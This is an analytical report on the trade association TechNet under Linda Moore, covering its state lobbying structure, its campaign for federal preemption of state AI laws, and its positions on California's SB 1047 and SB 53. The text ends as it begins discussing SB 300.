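# TechNet under Linda Moore: its leadership, its state policy team and its case on AI legislation

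## Linda Moore and the organization of TechNet's state team

TechNet is a trade association, funded by its member companies, that represents technology companies in the United States to lawmakers and the public. It lobbies Congress and federal agencies from Washington, D.C., and state legislatures through a team of eight regional directors. Linda Moore, a former Democratic political staffer, has led it since 2014. Members of the state team have written letters, testified and proposed amendments on artificial intelligence (AI) bills in California, Colorado and New York.

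### Members, money and governance

John Chambers of Cisco and the venture capitalist John Doerr co-founded TechNet in the late 1990s. Earlier in Moore's tenure, TechNet had 72 members. By 2023 it had nearly 100, including Amazon, Apple, Cisco, eBay, Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to CEO Update's profile of Moore, *Moore tackles tough issues at TechNet as IT advances pose societal problems*. Her current official biography, TechNet's *Linda Moore*, puts the number above 100. TechNet (2026) announced that three more companies, GoDaddy, Abridge and Founder Law, joined on December 3, 2026.

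TechNet is a 501(c)(6) organization under US tax law, a business league that pays no income tax on its dues but cannot offer donors a charitable deduction. Its revenue rose to almost two and a half times its 2021 level by 2024. CEO Update reported revenue of $6.4 million, based on the 2021 tax filing. Intellispect's *Technology Network*, a profile drawn from the later filing, gives $13.7 million for 2023, as does Cause IQ's *TechNet*. AssociationExecs' *TechNet*, a directory entry, has the most recent figures, with 2024 revenue of $15.75 million and expenses of $15.73 million. It lists two kinds of dues, "membership" and "supplemental", and a little investment income.

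The staff has also grown, though the counts differ. CEO Update reported 23 people in 2023, while the tax filing for that year gives 33. Part of the gap may be because the tax form counts everyone who was on the payroll at any point in the year. According to Intellispect, TechNet spent about $5.2 million on salaries and $1.8 million on lobbying fees to outside firms in 2023. Those fees cover both federal and state work, so they do not show what the state program costs.

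An Executive Council of senior company executives elects TechNet's chair. The council had eleven members when TechNet listed it in January 2025, including Kent Walker of Google, David Zapolsky of Amazon and the heads of much smaller firms. Mamoon Hamid, a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, became chair in June 2026 for a two-year term, according to TechNet. Apple's general counsel, Jennifer Newstead, joined the council that November.

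Moore told CEO Update that every member has "the same vote", whether it is a small startup or the largest company on the planet, but she did not say what members vote on. Google and Amazon had seats on the council, which most members do not have, so an equal vote does not necessarily mean equal influence over what TechNet does.

### Moore's career and her idea of the job

Moore grew up in Texas and studied English at the University of Texas at Austin. She then went into Democratic politics and worked on five presidential campaigns. She was a special assistant to the president and deputy political director in Bill Clinton's White House, according to Technical.ly. She was also field director of the Democratic Leadership Council, an organization of centrist Democrats, and a senior adviser to Senator Evan Bayh of Indiana.

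TechNet took nearly a year to find Moore. Her predecessor, Rey Ramsey, had come from One Economy, a nonprofit that brought internet access and technology training to people on low incomes. Corbin (2009), in *Schmidt, Otellini join tech lobby*, reported that Ramsey would start in January 2010. After Ramsey announced his departure, Alix Burns ran the organization as acting president. The Benton Institute's news summary *Linda Moore to head TechNet* at the time called the choice of Moore a major shift in strategy, from a leader with a business and technology background to a Washington political veteran.

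When Moore was interviewing for the post, her sister asked what she knew about technology, and Moore answered that the job was really about government advocacy. She told CEO Update that "you're running a perpetual campaign for your industry". TechNet's spending fits that description. Of the five outside contractors that Intellispect lists for 2023, four sold public relations or communications services, and the largest of them, Precision Strategies, received $870,000. TechNet also has federal and state political action committees (PACs), which raise money for candidates.

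Moore is still president and CEO of TechNet, which identified her by that title in a statement on July 21, 2026 (TechNet, 2026). According to her official biography, she has led the organization for 12 years.

### How the state program works

David Edmonson, senior vice president for state policy and government relations, runs the state program. Before joining TechNet in 2018, he led the Austin Tech Alliance, a civic nonprofit, and spent 12 years in Texas state government, where he worked for two state senators and for Greg Abbott, then the attorney general. The eight executive directors work under him, and each runs TechNet's lobbying in one group of states. One deputy director, Jose Torres, works in Sacramento, and a state policy coordinator supports the whole team. TechNet also hires contract lobbyists in the states it considers most important.

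The directors answer to the members through regional committees. According to TechNet's *State Policy Agenda*, each director holds regular meetings of a Public Policy Committee, where member companies hear about the progress of bills and discuss how to respond. Members get email updates between meetings. The directors also track bills and speak for TechNet in public. TechNet's *Benefits of Membership* also lists meetings with legislators, letters, testimony, fundraising events, and annual "lobby days," when company representatives visit a state capitol with TechNet staff. At the 2025 State Policy Conference in Orlando, nearly 120 company representatives met 22 policymakers.

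The state team also has a federal task, since TechNet lists "local support for federal initiatives" among the program's four missions. One such initiative is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. In 2023 Moore told CEO Update that preemption was the most important thing in a federal privacy law. As evidence, she cited the well over 100 privacy bills, often in conflict with one another, that her state team had seen in about 46 states.

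The table gives the latest director that TechNet has named for each region.

| Region | Executive director | Base | States and territories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest | Robert Boykin | Sacramento | California, Arizona, Hawaii, Nevada |
| Central | Andrew Wood | Denver | Colorado, Iowa, Kansas, Missouri, Nebraska, Utah, Wyoming |
| Northeast | Christopher Gilrein | Boston | Massachusetts, Connecticut, Maine, New Hampshire, New York, Rhode Island, Vermont |
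| Midwest | Ninia Linero | Chicago | Illinois, Indiana, Michigan, Minnesota, Ohio, Wisconsin |
| South | Jennifer Harris | Texas | Texas, Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico, Oklahoma, Puerto Rico |
| Southeast | Katie Kelly | Tallahassee | Florida, Alabama, Georgia, Kentucky, South Carolina, Tennessee |
| Mid-Atlantic | Margaret Durkin | Harrisburg | Pennsylvania, Delaware, Maryland, New Jersey, North Carolina, Virginia, West Virginia, Washington, D.C. |
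| Northwest | Rose Feliciano | Seattle | Washington, Alaska, Idaho, Montana, North Dakota, Oregon, South Dakota |

TechNet made two of these appointments in 2026. It announced on February 25 that Linero would replace Tyler Diers (TechNet, 2026), and it later gave Harris the post that Renzo Soto had held. Information on the other six comes from a January 2026 roster and undated staff pages, so a very recent change could be missing.

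Before joining TechNet, several directors worked in the state capitals where they now lobby. Boykin spent more than ten years on the staff of the California State Assembly, then worked for the self-driving car company Argo AI and for an association of health plans. Wood was policy director for the majority in the Colorado House and later a contract lobbyist in Denver. Harris held several staff posts in the Texas House. Linero instead ran state campaigns for another trade group, ACT | The App Association.

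### From four regions to eight

TechNet credits Moore with establishing the 50-state program. Its announcements show that the program grew during her tenure, but not how much state lobbying she inherited from Ramsey. When TechNet hired Laura Bennett as its California director, the program had four regions. TechNet then opened a Chicago office and appointed its first Midwest director, Jane McEnaney, in May 2018. By 2023 the program had seven regions, and Kelly's appointment to a separate Southeast region before the 2025 sessions brought the total to eight.

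California has had at least four directors in that time. Bennett came from Verizon. Cameron Demetre, who held the post after her, had been deputy director and had earlier worked in the state's Department of Finance. Dylan Hoffman was director by 2023, and Boykin started on March 17, 2025. The directors have covered fewer states as the program has grown. Bennett and Demetre each covered seven from Sacramento, including Colorado, while Hoffman covered six and Boykin covers four. Boykin also has the program's only deputy, and TechNet's *New Hires* records the appointment of Robyn Hines as the first California director of strategic affairs.

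Colorado got its own Denver-based director sometime between Demetre's appointment and 2023, when TechNet listed Ruthie Barko as head of a Central region centered on Colorado. Barko still had the job in March 2025, and Wood took over later that year. Barko therefore ran the Denver office when Colorado passed its AI law, SB 24-205, in 2024, and Wood inherited the dispute over changing it.

### Where a lobbyist can act on a state bill

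Details vary by state, but a bill usually passes through the same stages. A legislator drafts and introduces it, and a lobbyist may comment on the draft before anyone else sees it. The bill then goes to one or more committees on its subject. Lobbyists do most of their visible work at this stage, when they meet members and staff, send letters, testify at the hearing and offer replacement wording. A bill that would cost the state money often has to clear a budget committee too, and many bills stop there. If the committees approve the bill, the full chamber votes on it, and the second chamber goes through much the same process, except in Nebraska, which has only one chamber. Organizations write to the governor to ask for a signature or a veto. Lobbying can continue after the governor signs a bill, because an agency may have to write rules under the law or the legislature may amend it before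 it takes effect.

At most of these stages an organization can declare that it supports or opposes a bill. It can also take a conditional position. "Oppose unless amended" means that the organization formally opposes the bill but says it would drop its opposition if named changes were made, and "support if amended" is the counterpart on the supporting side. An organization can also stay neutral, or move to neutral once it has won enough changes. That move can matter a good deal to the bill's author, who can then tell colleagues that the industry no longer objects.

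Trade associations often take these positions together. A coalition letter is a letter to lawmakers that several organizations sign and one of them usually drafts. TechNet's name on such a letter is evidence that it agreed with the text, but not that its staff wrote it.

Official registers record some of this activity. The Wisconsin Ethics Commission's *TechNet* page names Moore as chief executive and links the organization to individual bills, such as Assembly Bill 302, on a sales tax exemption for data center equipment. The Maryland State Ethics Commission's *Registrant Information* for 2024, which is organized by lobbyist, lists TechNet as the employer and gives a period from January 4 to October 31. Such registers can help establish that TechNet lobbied, but they do not measure the outcome, and the only figures that do are TechNet's own.

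### The bill counts and the 87 percent

TechNet reports that its state team "engaged on" 775 bills in 45 states, Puerto Rico and Washington, D.C., in 2024, and 808 bills in all 50 states and the same two jurisdictions in 2025. These are a minority of the bills the team tracks, which TechNet put at nearly 3,300 when it announced Wood's appointment.

The increase of 33 bills is small compared with the growth in state legislation. FiscalNote's *2025 State Sessions Recap* counted more than 135,500 state bills in 2025, up around 55 percent from 87,500 the year before. Part of that rise occurred because Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas hold no regular session in even-numbered years. This probably also explains most of TechNet's increase from 45 states to 50.

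TechNet reports the same success rate, 87 percent, for both years. Moore's biography uses the term "success rate", while the membership page says that TechNet's policy position prevailed that often. Neither page defines its term, so it is unclear whether TechNet counts a bill that died without a hearing as a win, or one that passed with two of five changes it had asked for.

An invented example shows how much an association's success rate depends on which bills are counted. Suppose an association opposes 100 bills. Eighty would have died anyway, because their authors lost interest or the session ran out. Of the 20 with a real chance, the association's lobbying stops 7, and the other 13 become law as written. If every dead bill counts as a win, the association prevailed on 87 percent of the bills, but it could have reported 80 percent without lobbying at all. If only the bills with a real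 chance count, it prevailed on 7 of 20, or 35 percent.

Most state bills fail. Quorum's *2025 State Legislative Trends Report* (2025) counted 130,120 bills introduced by August of that year and 15,951 enacted, or about 12 percent. An organization that opposed bills picked at random, and counted each one that had not become law as a win, would have had a success rate of about 88 percent at that point without any lobbying.

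TechNet presumably spends its time on bills that look likely to move, which would make 87 percent harder to reach, and the death of a bill it supports should count as a loss. Some legislatures were still in session when Quorum counted. The rate could reflect a lot of influence or fairly little. To find out which, one would need a list of the 808 bills with TechNet's original position on each, the changes it asked for and the text that finally passed.

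## What Moore and TechNet say in public about AI regulation

In her 2023 interview with CEO Update, Moore said that guardrails on AI were "important and needed", but she did not propose any. She pointed to frameworks that Microsoft and Google had published, and she expected lawmakers to start with deepfakes in the 2024 election. She was much more definite about privacy, saying that a federal law that left state laws standing would just be "the 51st privacy standard". Within about a year and a half, TechNet was also calling for a federal AI law that would override state laws.

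### From privacy to AI

In April 2024 Moore was still applying the argument to privacy, in a statement TechNet (2024) published ahead of a House hearing. She counted 211 comprehensive privacy bills in 46 states since 2018 and said 18 states had passed "different, often conflicting" versions. She said this patchwork was confusing consumers and having "a chilling effect on our economy".

Six months later TechNet used almost the same words about AI. In a letter to congressional leaders of both parties on October 31, 2024, TechNet (2024) warned of a "growing patchwork" of state AI rules and a "chilling effect on America's global AI leadership", and asked for "full federal preemption". Carl Holshouser, an executive vice president, signed the letter. TechNet had tracked 69 state AI bills in 2023 and 473 by the end of October 2024.

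The case on privacy was stronger than the case on AI, because eighteen states already had privacy laws, while the evidence on AI consisted almost entirely of bills. TechNet was predicting that states would do with AI what they had done with privacy. It made the comparison explicitly in its January 2026 principles, *Artificial Intelligence*, where it warned that AI rules could become even more fragmented than privacy rules. In *State Artificial Intelligence*, its principles for state lawmakers, TechNet also asks them to pass comprehensive privacy laws before they regulate AI.

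### The AI for America campaign

On July 24, 2023, TechNet launched AI for America, a $25 million campaign of advertising, coalition-building and Capitol Hill events. According to Axios' *TechNet launches $25M AI education campaign* (2023), the industry wanted to keep talk of AI's dangers from overpowering its promise. The first event featured Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who later co-wrote the main House AI proposals of 2026.

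Moore complained in TechNet's announcement that too much of the recent conversation had been about "hypotheticals". She cited everyday uses such as navigating traffic, checking spelling, vacuuming the house and finding new music. She also listed weather forecasting, defense against cyberattacks, vaccine development and the early detection of cancer. These uses are real, but most have little to do with the laws TechNet later opposed. A law on the largest general-purpose models would not cover a spell checker, for example. The medical examples are more relevant, because some state bills cover AI in health care decisions.

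TechNet spent a six-figure sum on its first ad, "What If", which initially ran in the Washington market. Early in 2024 it extended the campaign to states considering AI bills. In the announcement, Moore said she wanted to address AI's risks "without stifling innovation" and that the best path forward was still a federal one. TechNet also included the campaign in its October 2025 slides for New Mexico legislators. The campaign's $25 million is nearly twice the $13.7 million that Intellispect gives as TechNet's revenue for 2023.

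### The 2025 moratorium and the executive order

In March 2025 TechNet (2025) asked the Trump administration for a moratorium on state laws "related specifically to the development of frontier AI models", to last until the country had national standards. States would keep some room to regulate high-risk consumer uses that no existing rule covered.

In May, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into their budget bill. The Senate recast it as a "temporary pause" and tied it to federal infrastructure money, according to IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers*. Moore backed the pause that June in an opinion piece based on a TechNet and Morning Consult poll. She wrote that 76 percent of voters supported a single national policy on AI, and that a pause would give Congress time to write one. TechNet went further in a fact sheet, *Get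 the Facts Congressional Pause on State AI Development Laws*, saying that "the American people want this pause". The 76 percent figure does not show that, because a voter can want one national policy and still want state laws to stay in force until Congress passes it.

TechNet also made the measure sound narrower than it was, calling it a pause on "state AI development laws" and saying states could still enforce their consumer protection, privacy and anti-discrimination laws. Forty state attorneys general expected it to affect "hundreds of existing and pending state laws", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*. The House text supports the attorneys general, because it covered state laws regulating AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, with an exception for general laws that treat AI like any other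 technology. A general ban on hiring discrimination would have survived, but a law specifically for AI hiring tools probably would not.

On June 29, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed on a shorter pause, and Moore applauded them in a TechNet statement. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

On October 27, TechNet repeated its request for a moratorium in comments to the White House science office, *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In November, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill (Alvarez, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, 2025), but Congress left it out.

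President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that sought to challenge or preempt state AI laws and told officials to write a legislative proposal. In TechNet's response, Moore called the order "an important step" and said Congress also needed to act. TechNet still needed legislation because an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

### Which federal duties TechNet accepts

By 2026 TechNet was asking for federal safety rules along with preemption of state laws. Its *2026 Federal Policy Agenda* (2026), which it took to Congress in March, called for a framework that "preempts conflicting state laws and establishes clear federal safety standards for AI". Moore responded to President Trump's legislative framework that same week, saying in a TechNet statement that a federal law should focus on high-risk uses and national security. She wanted the National Institute of Standards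 and Technology (NIST) to develop the standards.

The January 2026 principles are more specific about what a law should require.

| Possible duty | TechNet's position |
|---|---|
| Extra disclosures to users or regulators | Accepts them for high-risk uses that no existing rule covers |
| Developers informing deployers | Accepts a duty to share what deployers need to comply with the law |
| Disclosure of AI-generated content | Supports it, in line with industry practice |
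| Independent audits | Calls a mandate "premature" until technical standards exist |
| Shutdown requirements | Opposes them |
| Lawsuits by private individuals | Opposes them |

TechNet also supports a well-funded federal center for AI standards, as long as it does not regulate. TechNet lists four AI bills that it has endorsed in the current Congress. They would fund or organize research, standards, data and help for small businesses. As TechNet describes them, none would place a safety duty on AI developers.

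The audit question became important on June 4, 2026, when Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have required frontier developers to report to the government and undergo third-party audits, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* by Samp, Tobey and colleagues. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that it would also have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models".

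The draft therefore combined something close to the moratorium TechNet had requested with an audit mandate it opposed. Moore neither endorsed nor rejected it. In TechNet's statement, she said the draft "should help advance the long-overdue conversation in Congress" and did not mention audits. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft and kept independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Moore responded in another TechNet statement that the country needed a federal framework for evaluating national security risks, and called the June draft "a constructive starting point".

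### Which state duties TechNet wants removed

TechNet has described the scope of preemption in several ways. It asked for "full" preemption in 2024 and for a moratorium on frontier-model laws in 2025. In October 2025 it extended its request to state laws that limit the use of publicly available data, which developers need for training. Its 2026 principles would also override "additional or inconsistent" state rules wherever federal law already addresses a harm.

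That last request could affect many state laws. TechNet argues in the same document that federal civil rights laws already cover AI in hiring, housing, health care and lending. If so, a state law on AI discrimination in those areas would be "additional" and could be invalidated. Moore promised in her opinion piece that states could still regulate high-risk consumer uses where there were "clear regulatory gaps", but there may be few such gaps under TechNet's reading of existing law.

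Where state rules remain, TechNet wants them to be light. It asks states not to require outside audits or a public registry of AI systems, and not to let individuals sue. It wants companies to have a right to cure, a period to fix a violation before they face a penalty. It accepts that chatbots should identify themselves when a person might otherwise mistake them for a human.

### Testing the patchwork argument

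TechNet argues for preemption on the grounds that state laws differ, the costs of complying with them add up, small firms suffer most, and one federal standard would be better.

TechNet usually supports the first premise by counting bills. According to its March 2026 agenda, there were more than 1,200 in 2025 and already more than 1,700 in 2026. But most bills never become law, and companies only have to comply with those that do. Conflicting definitions are better evidence. In its October 2025 comments, TechNet said that states were defining terms such as "high-risk AI" differently and that this forced companies to design a separate compliance program for each state. It did not name the laws.

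State laws on frontier models are much more alike than those on automated decisions. BSA (2026), another software trade association, described the bills that New York and California passed as "similar". Those two states and Illinois also let developers meet certain state requirements by following a substantially equivalent federal standard, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). Check My Ads, an advocacy group that opposed the June draft, wrote that the few regulatory laws states had passed were "intentionally harmonized, not conflicting", which is easier to show for frontier laws than for laws on automated decisions. TechNet's examples of conflict come mainly from laws on how companies use AI, but it requested a moratorium on frontier laws. No state had passed a frontier law when TechNet first made that request, so it could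 not have known how similar they would be.

On the second premise, differences between state laws do not always multiply costs. If one state requires a safety report every year and another requires the same report every six months, a company can comply with both by filing twice a year. Costs do multiply when two states demand incompatible things, or the same information in different forms. Some supporters of preemption describe the problem differently from TechNet. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* argues that companies across the country end up following the most aggressive state's rules. If that is right, they bear the cost of one strict regime, not fifty, and the complaint is that California or New York sets policy for everyone else.

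Experience with privacy rules gives some support to TechNet's complaint about a patchwork of state laws. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* cites reporting that conflicting state rules on consent have made compliance harder. But Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) says the patchwork complaint "rings hollow" because other consumer industries already cope with state rules. TechNet also weakened its case by not estimating the cost of differing AI laws in its 2024 letter, Moore's opinion piece or its fact sheets.

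The premise about small firms is plausible, because a startup may need much the same legal advice as Google without having a large legal department, but it depends on whom a law covers. California's frontier law, SB 53, puts its most extensive duties on companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. At a hearing in September 2025, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said he did not want to give startups the same obligations as Google, Meta or OpenAI, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The premise works better for laws on the use of AI, because a company with 60 employees that uses AI to screen job applicants in several states may have to work out each state's rules for itself.

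Many critics accept the fourth premise, at least in principle. ARI (2025), an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, agreed that preemption could streamline compliance. Wiener said at the same hearing that a single federal regulation would be ideal, but that he did not expect one soon because "Congress has never passed even a basic data privacy law". The AI company Anthropic, which supported SB 53, also preferred federal rules but said that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". He argued that without a federal plan, it would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy (Senate Commerce Committee, *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*).

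TechNet's privacy campaign is good evidence for Wiener's objection. Moore was asking for a preemptive federal privacy law in 2023 and was still asking in 2026, when 22 states had their own, according to TechNet. On AI, she argues that a pause gives Congress time to act while states keep enforcing their general consumer protection laws. That does not address the possibility that Congress never acts. The moratorium TechNet requested in 2025 had no end date, so without national standards it would have continued indefinitely. The June 2026 draft dealt with the objection better because it set a three-year limit and also imposed federal duties.

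Congress has continued to move slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By late November Congress was weighing a federal "floor", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). States could exceed this minimum standard, so it would not end the patchwork of state laws that TechNet objects to.

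The National Governors Association has proposed that federal rules cover national risks while states protect consumers, workers and children, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘Humans must stay in control’*. Moore proposed a similar division in her 2025 opinion piece, except that she would let states act only where existing law leaves a gap.

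## Letters and testimony on AI bills in California

While TechNet was asking Congress to override state AI laws, its Sacramento office was trying to stop or change California's AI bills one at a time. Dylan Hoffman represented TechNet on SB 1047 in 2024, and Robert Boykin has handled the bills since 2025. Both worked largely through coalition letters. Their positions are fairly easy to trace because California committee staff publish an analysis before each hearing, explaining the bill, quoting letters from both sides and listing who has registered a position.

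### SB 1047 and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to prevent catastrophes involving the most powerful AI models. The March 2024 version required a developer to make a "positive safety determination" before training such a model, which meant reasonably ruling out a "hazardous capability", such as helping someone create a biological weapon. The developer would have certified its finding to a new state office under penalty of perjury. Fines could have reached 10 percent of a model's development cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

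TechNet opposed SB 1047 outright. Hoffman is a named signatory of *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a March 26 letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee from the California Chamber of Commerce and seven other organizations. Ronak Daylami of the Chamber signed for the whole group, so the wording was probably the Chamber's.

The coalition's best argument was that the bill required a safety finding before training started, although developers learn what a model can do by training and testing it. The signatories also objected that developers would be liable for what other people did with their models. This was a particular problem for open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. They wanted the federal AI Safety Institute to finish its work first, and they warned of a patchwork of state rules. They also argued against using computing power to decide which models to cover, because "smaller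 and/or less performant models can present much greater risks".

By June Wiener had agreed to a narrower bill. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Before training a model, developers would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. They would also have needed a risk assessment before releasing it and outside audits from 2028, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Committee staff called these requirements "not onerous" and noted that a developer would only have to shut down copies it controlled. Staff still listed TechNet among the bill's opponents.

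In its August *Floor Alert*, the Chamber urged legislators to vote no. It acknowledged that amendments had touched on the perjury penalty and the timing of training, two of the March complaints, but still considered the bill "fundamentally flawed". It said much more than before about startups, which it argued could lose the chance to build on the most capable models. The text identifies the Chamber's allies only as "above organizations", so it is not good evidence of TechNet's position that month.

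Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk settings. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. "Safety protocols must be adopted," he wrote, and added that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act.

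About three weeks later, TechNet gave Colorado legislators a different account of the veto. Its *AI Impact Task Force Presentation* (2024) says "Governor recognized tremendous risk to CA economy and tech industry". Newsom worried about curtailing innovation, but in the long passages that the Assembly committee later reprinted, he did not mention a risk to the economy or the tech industry. A legislator who relied on the slide would have thought Newsom vetoed the bill to protect the industry, and would not have learned that he wanted safety rules.

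TechNet could have said, more accurately, that Newsom's criticism of size thresholds was very close to the coalition's argument in March, although the similarity does not show that the letter persuaded him.

### SB 53 and the joint letter

After the veto, Newsom asked a working group of academics and policy experts to study frontier models. The group reported in June 2025, and Wiener based SB 53 partly on its recommendations. SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose how they manage risk, whereas SB 1047 would have barred the release of some models.

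*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September 11 hearing, describes the bill's requirements for developers of frontier AI models. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also summarize its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. Smaller developers must publish only basic facts about each model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The bill also protects employees who report serious risks.

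TechNet's position was "oppose unless amended", softer than its outright opposition to SB 1047. It set out its remaining objections in a joint letter with the Chamber and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA).

The three associations objected to the bill's revenue threshold because they wanted the bill to focus on the risk of a model, not the size of its developer. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small developers can build powerful and potentially dangerous models. They took the example from the governor's working group, which had also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size.

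However, the associations wrote as if SB 53 exempted every frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue, when those companies still had to publish basic information and report incidents. DeepSeek is also a weak example, because a company that matched larger rivals with much less computing power, as DeepSeek became known for doing, could have avoided the full duties even without the revenue threshold. Those duties would still have applied only to developers that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

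The objection is also hard to reconcile with the industry's concern for small firms. In July, committee staff had proposed a revenue threshold, then $100 million, specifically to avoid burdening startups. In a letter that month, the coalition had warned against "stifling innovation in lower-resourced environments". TechNet also cites the cost to small firms as a reason for preemption. A law could address both concerns by covering dangerous models, whoever builds them, and leaving other startups alone. But that requires a way to identify dangerous models, and the coalition suggested only that the bill might anticipate future national or international benchmarks.

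TechNet's largest members also had an interest in the threshold. Google and Meta would have been above it at either figure, while some of their competitors would have been below it.

The associations asked Wiener to state that a developer's duties do not extend to a model that an unaffiliated company has substantially modified. This was reasonable, because if someone downloads an open model and removes its safeguards, the original developer may never find out.

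**Trade secrets and quarterly reports.** The bill required large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they used internally. The associations called quarterly reports unnecessary and feared that hackers or foreign governments could obtain them. They did not mention that a developer could propose another reasonable schedule. They also quoted the working group's warning about disclosing specific vulnerabilities, but that warning was about public disclosure, and these summaries were confidential and exempt from California's public records law under the bill. The associations had a stronger point about documents that companies must publish, because a company that removes a trade secret has to describe and justify the redaction.

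The associations argued that existing law protected whistleblowers at AI companies and that one industry should not have its own rules. But most of the laws they described protect people who report illegal conduct or unsafe working conditions. The working group had noted that a company can take a serious risk, and even break its own safety policy, without breaking any law. The associations had a stronger argument when they said that people could disagree about what counts as a "specific and substantial danger".

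The associations objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error and asked for a 60-day right to cure. The $1 million was a maximum, and the actual fine depended on the severity of the violation. Still, the complaint had merit, because the July version had been gentler on minor mistakes. The amendments in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) capped the fine for an unknowing and harmless violation at $10,000 and gave a first offender 30 days to fix it. By September, Wiener had replaced these tiers with the single maximum.

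### The September hearing

The bill returned to the committee on September 11 because Wiener had amended it substantially on the Assembly floor. Each main witness had two minutes. Daylami, speaking for the Chamber, mostly referred the members to the letter. According to CalMatters' transcript, Boykin then spoke for only a few seconds, aligning himself with the Chamber's comments and thanking Wiener for his work. Boykin's testimony therefore confirms TechNet's position but adds no argument.

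The committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked why the large platforms had taken no position on the bill. Wiener replied that he could not speak for them, and noted that the associations at the hearing still opposed it unless amended. One possible reason for the platforms' silence is that a trade association lets a company oppose a bill without putting its own name on the record. The companies may also have disagreed among themselves. In July the coalition had told legislators that there were "competing viewpoints in industry" on parts of the bill, and Anthropic sent a lobbyist to the hearing to support it.

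The committee approved the bill 12 to 1. Newsom signed it on September 29 and praised it for protecting communities while letting the industry grow, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

### What changed in SB 53, and who changed it

Committee staff listed 13 ways the bill had been narrowed since July "to address opposition concerns". The table compares these changes with the requests in the coalition's July letter. TechNet was part of that coalition, as the three associations indicated in September when they called the letter "our July 12th letter".

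| Change by September 2025 | Related request in the July letter |
|---|---|
| No independent audits, which were due to start in 2030 | None; the committee proposed the audits after the letter |
| Revenue threshold of $500 million instead of $100 million | None; the coalition objected to a focus on developer size |
| No coverage of models below the computing threshold | A clearer focus on frontier models |
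| Yearly advice from the Department of Technology, instead of Attorney General rules, on which developers to cover | Limits on the Attorney General's authority |
| Narrower definitions, with "dangerous capabilities" merged into "catastrophic risk" | Fewer overlapping terms |
| Exemptions for publicly available information, loss of equity value and lawful federal activity | An exclusion for publicly available data |
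| Simpler disclosures, with lighter duties for smaller developers | Less detail, and use of existing model cards |
| Actual harm required for some types of incident | No vague triggers for reporting |
| Exception for reasonable, good-faith false statements | A requirement of intent |
| Maximum penalty of $1 million instead of $10 million | None; the committee proposed the amounts after the letter |
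| No whistleblower protection for contractors | A separate term that covers both employees and contractors |
| No local regulation of frontier models | None |
| Confidential summaries of internal risk assessments instead of public ones | Broader confidentiality in general |

Several of these changes are close to what the coalition wanted, especially those on the Attorney General, the definitions and false statements. This does not show that the coalition, let alone TechNet, caused them. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group also opposed the bill. Wiener told the committee that he had worked with "stakeholders including the administration", and the public record does not show who asked for what in those talks.

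Two of the changes suggest that other people also influenced the bill. The coalition did not want contractors to count as employees, but it had suggested a way to keep protecting them, and the final bill dropped them altogether. Wiener also raised the revenue threshold, even though the coalition disliked judging developers by size. In both letters, the coalition requested a 60-day right to cure and a more flexible deadline for incident reports, but it got neither.

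### SB 300 and the companion chatbot law

TechNet led a letter on SB 300, a bill about companion chatbots, which are AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. California had just adopted its first law on these chatbots, SB 243 by Senator Steve Padilla, which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Newsom signs bill to protect minors from ‘unregulated’ AI chatbots*.

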